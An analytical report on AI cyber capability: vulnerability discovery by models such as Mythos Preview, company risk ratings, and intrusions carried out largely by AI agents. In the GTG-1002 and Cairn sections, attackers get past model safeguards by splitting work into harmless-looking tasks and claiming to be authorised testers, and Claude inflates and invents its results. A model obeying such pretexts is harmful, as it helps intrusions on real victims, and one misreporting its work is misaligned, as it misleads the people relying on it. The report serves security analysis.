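The post, as KBY Technologies reports it, called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC added that it was not proof that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of real networks in UK organisations, especially those that fell short of government-backed security standards, but thought such attacks would probably be detectable.

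This statement is weaker than the headline suggests. The probability yardstick defines "likely" as 55% to 75% but does not define "possible", so the phrase covers a wide range. "A proportion" could mean one network in a hundred or half of them. The NCSC may have had to be this vague, because a test on one simulated company cannot show how many real companies are equally vulnerable.

The post is consistent with the agency's November forecast that attackers would mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods, because a test of what AI can do doesn't show how attackers will use it. Criminals who can break into unpatched systems with ordinary methods have little reason to pay for original research on a hardened system.

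The capability may not stay with a few companies for long. AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, so the NCSC expects them to reach a comparable level during 2027. That forecast matters more for uplift than the success of GPT-6.2 Astra, because users can remove the safeguards from a model that runs on their own computers.

The NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also told them to install updates on internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. This advice would be sensible even if the models did much worse against real defenders, because following it also protects against ordinary attackers.

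### From test scores to company ratings

AI developers use their own safety policies to turn test results into formal ratings. These policies can require a company to add safeguards when a model gets a certain rating, so their wording matters as much as the test score.

| Date | Model | Judgment | Rule, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early-warning threshold reached | The model is approaching the level at which it could significantly help with high-impact attacks |
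| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | The model removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical | The model can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems unaided, or devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a general goal |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | The same |

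Google's early warning is designed to go off before a model becomes dangerous, and Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the danger level itself. OpenAI gave its first High rating, to GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution. It had no definite evidence that the model met the threshold but could not rule it out. Neither decision was a finding that the model had given attackers substantial help.

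Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4's cyber skills, but its safety policy had no formal cyber threshold when the model came out in May 2025. In 2026 the company restricted the release of Mythos Preview, a stronger response than many ratings would have required. A comparison of the companies' labels alone would not show this difference.

OpenAI rated several more models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, before it announced its first Critical rating, for GPT-6 Astra, on 1 September 2026, according to the Korean PyTorch forum's *Path to Astra* (2026). A Critical rating requires safeguards during a model's development as well as before its release. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.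 Finding one flaw in a well-maintained browser can take a skilled researcher weeks.

"Zero Energy" later gave the rating some outside support. Thesis9 reports that AISI considered the result evidence for the second part of OpenAI's rule, because the models had devised a new attack from a general goal. It is debatable whether the target was "hardened", since it had strong protections but no active defenders. The browser and operating system flaws are evidence for the first part of the rule, and they were in real software, so the Critical rating does not depend on the range alone.

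OpenAI's rule is about what a model can do, which tests on a cyber range can come close to settling. Google's rule is about how much the model would help an attacker, so Google also has to judge what attackers could already do and whether they would use the model.

The ratings also apply to models without their safeguards. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on help with risky cyber tasks. OpenAI offers a version that refuses fewer requests only to approved security specialists, and it monitors how they use it.

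## Software flaws found by AI, from single bugs to thousands

In 2023 OpenAI's outside experts judged GPT-4 worse than existing tools at finding new software flaws. By November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had listed almost 38,000 suspected flaws that its models found in open-source software, and had reported more than 5,000 of them to the software's maintainers. Most of the evidence on how well AI finds flaws comes from real searches like these, because the leading models score near the maximum on the benchmarks.

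### How an AI search works

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic searched for flaws:

1. The model ranks a program's files by how likely they are to contain a flaw. A file that handles data from the internet ranks high, and one that only lists constants ranks low.
2. Many copies of the model start work, each on a different file, so that they don't all report the same bug.
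3. Each copy reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check. It repeats this until it can demonstrate a flaw or gives up.
4. Another copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.
5. Human specialists check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers.

The third step filters out many wrong guesses. Anthropic mostly looked for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory assigned to it. A standard tool reliably detects these while the program runs, leaving little doubt about whether an error is real. Mistakes in a program's logic usually have no such automatic check.

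### Why zero-days are good evidence

Nobody has published anything about a zero-day, so a model that finds one cannot have memorised the answer, as it might have with a flaw that was already public.

A zero-day may still resemble flaws that people have already written about. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, wrote in May 2026 that AI tools had found many new examples of familiar errors in his code but no new kind of error. This resemblance weakens zero-days as evidence of a model's originality more than as evidence of the threat, because attackers can do plenty of damage with familiar errors.

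After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into a working exploit, and some flaws never become one. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, but Anthropic thought it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but failed to build a working exploit for it.

### From one SQLite bug to hundreds of flaws

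Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws. In November 2024, Project Zero announced the agent's first real find, an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program (Google Project Zero, 2024). SQLite's developers had fixed the error in October, on the day they heard about it. Willison (2024), in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, notes that the fix came before the faulty code reached a release.

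Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro to look for variants of flaws that people had already found, which is easier than searching with no lead. Its makers thought a fuzzer built for the same program would probably be "at least as effective", as Hasnain quotes them in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. A fuzzer is an ordinary testing tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes.

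In July 2025, Google's *A summer of security* reported that Big Sleep had found a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were likely to use soon. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. However, Google's threat analysts had supplied information for the search. Google refused SecurityWeek's request for technical details, so outsiders can't tell how much the analysts had narrowed the search or how close an attack was.

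A month later, teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. Together they found most of the flaws that the organisers had planted, 54 in all, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Planted flaws let judges count what the systems missed, which is impossible in a search of ordinary software.

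By mid-2025 commercial systems were also competing with people. An automated system from the security company XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Companies had accepted many of its reports, which is evidence that it did useful work on real targets. But the ranking rewards quantity as well as skill, which favours a system that can examine many websites at once. XBOW's staff also checked the reports before submitting them.

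*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in the browser in all of 2025. All 112 bugs that Anthropic sent Mozilla were real, but most were not security flaws.

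### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. It reported thousands of flaws that it believed were of high or critical severity. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

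The best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The flaw was hard to spot because it depended on two mistakes in the code, and the first was usually harmless by itself.

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Anthropic ran the search about a thousand times for a total of just under $20,000, and those runs also produced several dozen other findings. That averages several hundred dollars per finding, not counting the cost of having people check them.

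Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. In one test, the models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. In another, they searched about a thousand open-source projects for crashes, with one run from each of roughly 7,000 starting points.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for the Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
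| Crashes in the two least serious classes | Up to about 275 | 595 |
| Complete control of a fully updated program | 0 | 10 |

Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit the Firefox flaws. The 181 successes are not 181 different flaws, because the model could exploit the same flaw more than once. Mozilla had fixed all the flaws in the next version of the browser, so the test measured exploit development, not discovery.

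In the second test, Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, a much smaller improvement than in exploits. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the model's clearest advance was in exploit development.

AI sometimes built exploits for the flaws it found. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and, without human help, built an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the machine. Anthropic also reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find this kind of flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is closer to evidence of uplift than any of the counts of flaws, because it concerns what a person could do with the model. But Anthropic did not say how many engineers tried, how many failed or what they could have done with an older model.

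### Claims that nobody could check

More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic made its announcement. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic described only a few. Outsiders could check those examples, but not the claim that there were thousands more.

Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing hashes of its reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and even a small change produces a different code. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can check whether it matches the hash from April. A match shows that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

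The main evidence for the larger claim came from outside contractors who reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic calculated that, if the other findings were similar, it had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But it had been sending the most severe bugs to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

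In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". He also thought the press had repeated the company's claims uncritically, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before other developers released models with similar abilities.

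The restriction reflected Anthropic's judgment that AI would help attackers, and the company spent money and gave up sales to act on it. It also brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity, and Stenberg called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Anthropic may have benefited from the publicity and still sincerely believed in the danger.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

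These figures came from the organisations that owned the software, which makes them more credible than the model's own ratings. But they don't show how much of the increase the model caused, because the partners were also searching harder, using free credits.

In October 2026 Anthropic moved the project's members into a wider programme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify.

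### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026) quoted the first figures in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

By November maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. The fixes still amounted to less than 2% of the suspected flaws.

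The top row of the table counts "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94.2% of those as valid. However, "valid" includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because nobody can normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

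Almost two-thirds of the reports to maintainers had not gone through that outside check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms.

AI was now finding flaws faster than people could report and fix them. The firms had confirmed more than 4,000 findings that they had not reported to maintainers. In May Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers, who are often volunteers, had asked it to slow down. Until a flaw is fixed, it remains open to any attacker whose model can find it.

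Outsiders can now check some of Anthropic's findings, including serious flaws in important software, but they still have only the company's word for most of them. The published entries include flaws in the Linux operating system, the PostgreSQL database and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. A critical flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, could have let an attacker make a fake bank website look genuine.

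### How serious the flaws were

Mythos Preview's severity ratings looked less reliable as more people checked them. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found 90.6% were valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

Maintainers were stricter still about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's records almost five months after the launch. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These findings were the furthest along at the time, so the gap may differ for the rest.

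Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary counted 421 fixed flaws, but its detailed list showed only 202. The list contained 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt the high rate of valid findings, although a withdrawn finding can still be a real bug. In 18 cases maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own data on vulnerabilities, but anyone could repeat these comparisons with Anthropic's published records.

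The disagreement over severity matters for judgments about attackers because a total that counts low-severity bugs together with critical flaws exaggerates the danger. A low-severity bug may need such unusual conditions that nobody could exploit it in practice.

### Could cheaper models have found them?

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, argued that Anthropic's results did not require a model as advanced as Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), AISLE researcher Stanislav Fort tested small, cheap models on code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw. Results on the subtler OpenBSD flaw were mixed, with one open-weight model identifying the whole problem and another classifying the code as secure.

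Fort had given the models only the relevant code, with some explanation of what it did. In a real search, a model must first find that code among thousands of files. Fort acknowledged this limit, but argued that a well-designed system can narrow the search before the model examines any code closely. In his view, the expertise built into the whole system matters more than the model.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw every time in the original code, but they raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right every time on both versions.

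False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain a flaw. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones produces about 2,000 false alarms, so reviewers find one real flaw in every 200 reports. A model that catches only eight but wrongly flags 0.1% of the sound ones produces about ten false alarms, and almost half of its reports are real. The second model is far more useful to reviewers, even though it misses two flaws.

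AISLE later answered the objection about selected code. *System Over Model* reports that AISLE's search software repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw when run across a whole codebase, using models as small as those in the first test. For *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran the software on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run found it. The greater problem was that there were so many false alarms that the real flaw was hard to pick out.

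AISLE's earlier record is stronger evidence that AI could find important flaws before Mythos Preview. AISLE had been searching open-source software since mid-2025 and counted more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects, including all 12 in one OpenSSL release. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* lists three CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle, and five for AISLE and one for Anthropic in an OpenSSL release. AISLE chose which comparisons to publish, but the CVEs are public.

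Small models can therefore find at least some of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous, if a good system guides them and somebody sorts through the results. Fort's tests are much weaker evidence that small models can write exploits. The models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none devised the method Mythos Preview had used to get around the main obstacle, and Fort did not test whether their alternatives worked.

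### One low-severity flaw in curl

Curl runs on billions of devices, and its developers had already used several AI tools to check it. Those tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. In May 2026 Stenberg received a report from a scan with Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug.

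Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. But he also wrote that modern AI tools were much better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that many others in the industry thought the result showed how secure curl was. Later findings make this hard to accept. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that in June curl's developers fixed 18 vulnerabilities found in a community effort after the Mythos scan. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview scanned it.

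By October there were 22 more vulnerabilities, which Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. One was of high severity, a rating curl's developers had given to only two flaws since 2021. By November 2026, they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

Curl still had many undiscovered flaws in May, but the scan was a weak test of what Mythos Preview could do. A third party ran it, and Stenberg did not know how much computing power it used. The report describes checking suspected flaws by rereading the code, whereas Anthropic's method runs the program. Anthropic had also searched OpenBSD about a thousand times. The curl result strongly suggests that one scan with the model can miss many flaws, but it gives little reason to think older models are just as capable.

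Curl later joined a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects. In November it received 45 reports of vulnerabilities, as described by Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The team's verdicts were:

- five vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 ordinary bugs
- three reports that did not describe a bug
- one report that was completely wrong, whose proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

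Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the rate of valid findings that Anthropic gives for its reviewed candidates. But only 11% identified vulnerabilities by curl's standard, which the project had recently made stricter.

Stenberg also said that false reports written by AI had practically disappeared since the spring. So many accurate ones replaced them that curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so that they could rest. In late October they began handling less serious flaws in public, partly to let more people help. They accepted that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

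### The rise in CVEs

To look for the effect of Mythos Preview in public records, Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In a later Epoch AI count, the June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the announcement of Mythos Preview.

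The timing suggests a connection, and the rise is too large to be an ordinary fluctuation. But spending on searches rose at the same time. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had started a similar effort called Daybreak. The publicity also made more people look for flaws. In simplified form:

flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much in May as in 2025, older models that found the same number of flaws per dollar could have produced the whole increase. If they spent twice as much, each dollar found about 1.8 times as many flaws. The CVE count is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The NCSC chief executive's argument is weakened by the same problem, because it relies on the hundreds of flaws that software makers were fixing in single updates.

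CVE counts are also imperfect because organisations record many flaws some time after finding them and fix others without creating a CVE. A rise in CVEs does not mean that software has become less secure, since most of these flaws already existed and defenders found them first. The counts also do not measure whether attackers exploited more of them.

Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were also very good. It thought the model's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity. The claim about false alarms has held up fairly well, with support from Cloudflare and curl. The claim about severity looks weaker after Garrity's comparison with maintainers' ratings, though that comparison did not include older models, which may have been worse.

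### What a fixed-budget comparison would show

A fair test would give an older model and a newer one the same budget to search the same software. Testers would need to:

1. choose programs that neither model had searched before, and give both models the same version
2. give both models the same supporting software and the same amount of human review
3. have reviewers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them
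4. count the different flaws they confirmed at each level of severity
5. repeat the test with small and large budgets.

The first condition avoids a problem in the curl case, where earlier tools had already removed the easier flaws. The last condition is necessary because a cheap model might do well at first and then run out of flaws it can recognise, while a stronger model keeps finding more.

If the older model found about as many serious flaws, the rise in CVEs would mostly reflect spending, and attackers could have run similar searches before April 2026. If the newer model found many more, finding flaws would have become cheaper, and restricting Mythos Preview would have denied attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere.

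The result could depend on how the budget is measured. After the free credits, Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. The smallest model in Fort's test cost $0.11 per million tokens. It could read more than 200 times as much code for the same money, so it might win a test with equal spending but lose one with equal tokens. Including reviewers' wages in the budget would help the model with fewer false alarms.

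Anthropic's search of a thousand open-source projects comes closest to such a test. Both models got the same number of runs, but one model's runs may have cost far more than the other's, and a crash is not always a vulnerability. XBOW compared models on equal numbers of tokens and reported "absolutely unprecedented precision" from Mythos Preview, which describes the model's accuracy more than how many flaws it can find.

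The total number of flaws found matters to defenders, who want to find every serious one. An attacker may need only one flaw that works against the chosen victim, and would care most about the cost of finding and exploiting it.

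## Intrusions carried out largely by AI agents

In 2025 Anthropic published two accounts of attackers who had used its Claude models to carry out intrusions as well as prepare them. In the second, it reported that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the attackers' "tactical" work, which became the best-known figure on the subject. Both accounts relied mainly on Anthropic's own records. In autumn 2026 other companies and several governments reported similar intrusions.

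### An extortion campaign in summer 2025

Anthropic (2025) described the first case in August. A criminal whom the company labelled GTG-2002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, to steal data and extort money. *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic's AI in Global Extortion Campaign* (Constantinescu, 2025) reported that the campaign targeted at least 17 organisations. These included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot*. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them as ransomware does.

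Claude helped throughout, from initial research on targets to the ransom note. It also analysed stolen financial data to help set the demands, which ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what might once have taken a team of sophisticated attackers. This was an expert's judgment of uplift, not a measurement. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* also quotes him as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the August case. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude worked at every stage while a person told it what to do next. But Klein's description makes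 the August case sound almost autonomous, and Anthropic's later one makes the November case look like a bigger advance.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by GTG-1002, the company's name for a group it said was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for ten days, closing accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

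The attackers had built software that divided an intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

People made decisions at four main points:

1. They chose the target and started the operation. Claude then examined the target's systems and looked for flaws.
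2. They reviewed what Claude had found and approved the move to an actual break-in.
3. They approved the use of stolen login details to move through the network, especially into sensitive systems.
4. They decided what data to take and keep, after Claude had sorted it by its value as intelligence.

Claude kept a written record throughout, which let the attackers resume after a break. Anthropic found signs that the attackers later passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

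Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic wrote that the attackers therefore had to check every result carefully and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This is hard to reconcile with how little time people spent in Anthropic's two worked examples. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. That is enough time to read a summary and approve it, but probably not to check hours of work by an unreliable agent. Perhaps the examples show operations that went well, or the attackers did much of their checking at other times.

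### What "80 to 90 percent" could mean

Any figure for AI's share of an operation has the same basic form:

AI's share = AI's work ÷ (AI's work + people's work)

The share of the work done by AI depends on the unit of work. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". These measure different things, even though the percentages add up to 100, because total effort would also include choosing targets and building the attackers' software. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not define a unit.

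Its first worked example, which runs from scanning a target to exploring the network inside, can be counted in several ways:

| Unit | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad tasks | 5 | 2 (a review and an approval) | 71% |
| Detailed steps | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Working time | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 86% to 99% |
| Decisions to go ahead with the break-in | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The first two rows describe the same work, but splitting Claude's five tasks into their 14 listed steps raises its share by about 16 percentage points (from 71.4% to 87.5% before rounding). The range for working time comes from pairing the shortest time for one side with the longest for the other. In the database example, Claude's share is 82% by steps and the same 86% to 99% by working time.

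Decisions are the hardest unit to count because the result depends on which choices are included. People made all the choices that Anthropic considered strategic, but Claude chose which systems to examine and which login details to try. If each of those choices counts as a decision, AI made nearly all of them.

Claude's share of the time also depends on whether the count includes building the software. If the attackers had spent 100 hours building it and Claude had then worked for four hours on each of 30 targets, Claude's share would have been about 55%, even with no human supervision. On the next 30 targets, with the software already built, its share would have been close to 100%.

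None of these figures measures uplift. Suppose an AI completes 90 useful steps and people complete 10, so the AI's share is 90%. If the AI then spends another 100 steps trying login details that don't work, its share rises to 95%, even though those steps didn't help the attackers.

Some accounts soon omitted the word "tactical". The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of "the operation". That wording suggests that AI also did most of the planning, whereas Anthropic had said that people chose the targets and approved each major step.

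### The objections to Anthropic's account

Some security researchers doubted the November account or thought Anthropic had exaggerated its importance. One complaint was that it contained almost nothing others could check. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, so that other organisations can search their records for the same attacker. Anthropic published none, and it did not name the victims or explain why it linked the group to China.

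Anthropic did notify affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, who may have received more detail. Indicators could have helped to confirm that the intrusions happened and who was behind them, but not how much of the work AI had done, so they would have settled less than some critics implied. The best evidence of AI's share was in Claude's conversations, which Anthropic held. The company also argued that the pace of the attack, with several operations a second, proved that a model was acting autonomously, but this argument is weaker because ordinary scanning software can work just as fast.

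Critics also pointed out that the attackers mostly used standard, freely available tools, and that hackers had automated such tools for years. Anthropic agreed that the tools were standard, but argued that the advance lay in having AI coordinate them, and that this made the method easier for others to copy. Unlike an ordinary script, which follows instructions written beforehand, Claude read each result and chose what to do next. This difference is better evidence that AI saves attackers labour than that it makes new kinds of attack possible.

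The low success rate was another reason for doubt. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one in six of its 30 targets. Nobody knows whether the same hackers would have done better or worse without AI, and Anthropic published no comparison. However, a low success rate matters less when each failure takes little of the attackers' time. The two worked examples together took at most half an hour of a person's time. At half an hour per target, people would have spent only 15 hours on all 30, not counting the time to build the software and any checking done elsewhere. Spies may also consider a few important victims worth many failures, and Anthropic wrote that the attackers had gained access to major technology companies and government agencies.

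Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its models look powerful, and it ended its account by encouraging security teams to use AI for defence. But it also admitted that attackers had used a false story to get past Claude's safeguards, and that Claude had then made up some of its results. These embarrassing admissions make it less likely that the account was simply an advertisement, though they do not confirm the 80 to 90 percent figure.

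### Later corroboration from Cairn

A year later, researchers outside Anthropic documented a similar campaign that used different models. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated Chinese-speaking attackers who used Cairn, an agentic hacking framework that anyone can download (Zorz, 2026, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*). The attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained access to systems or data at ten of them.

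The attackers often typed little more than the target's web domain and a one-line goal. Cairn then repeatedly had a model review the information gathered so far, choose an action, carry it out and record the result. Cairn stopped when the model judged that the goal had been reached or that no options remained, or when the operator intervened. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. Unit 42 thought that a single person or a small team had run all of them, including attempts on 19 organisations within two weeks.

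The results were serious for some victims. At an American teachers' union, Cairn recorded access to more than a million members' records. At a semiconductor company the attackers created new administrator accounts, and at a standards body they altered a document used in a live ballot. The attackers used Chinese models from Zhipu and DeepSeek. As in the GTG-1002 case, they claimed to be doing authorised security tests, and neither company's models refused.

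People still did more than set the one-line goals. The attackers had customised Cairn, and they appear to have brought in a stronger DeepSeek model when a weaker one failed. Somebody had also gathered details of one target company's remote-access system before the operation began.

Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. The attacks exploited familiar flaws, such as weak passwords and outdated software. So even an almost fully automated Cairn operation does not contradict the NCSC's May 2025 forecast, which was about fully automated *advanced* attacks.

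*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study for the security company NorForge, gives further evidence that people used Cairn this way. It found more than 20 control panels exposed on the internet that were probably connected with malicious activity. It also found many that seemed to belong to legitimate testers, so the presence of the software alone is not evidence of a crime.

These investigations make it much more believable that, as Anthropic reported, AI agents can carry out most of the technical steps of real intrusions with little human input, using ordinary methods. But the investigations do not corroborate the GTG-1002 case itself. Anthropic is still the only source for its victims, its link to the Chinese state and the 80 to 90 percent figure. Comparing the success rates is also a poor way to measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the targets differed and the two companies may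 have counted successes differently.

### Artex

Artex drew more attention than any other framework in autumn 2026. Its developer, whom news reports identified as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua, published it on the software-sharing site GitHub that summer. It can work with almost any language model, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and DeepSeek. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that on 8 October the developer acknowledged criminals had abused Artex but denied responsibility for their crimes, and that he later removed it.

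Removing it did little to limit its spread, because other people had already made copies and a commercial version remained available. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels visible on the internet. A separate count covering June to late November, cited in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. Some panels belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so neither figure is a count of attackers. The makers of a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, withdrew its free version after attackers abused it, but independent copies remained, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

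The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces. The FBI dated malicious use of Artex to at least August and listed targets in ten sectors, from finance to healthcare. In South Korea, attackers had stolen the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another group had compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed that attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

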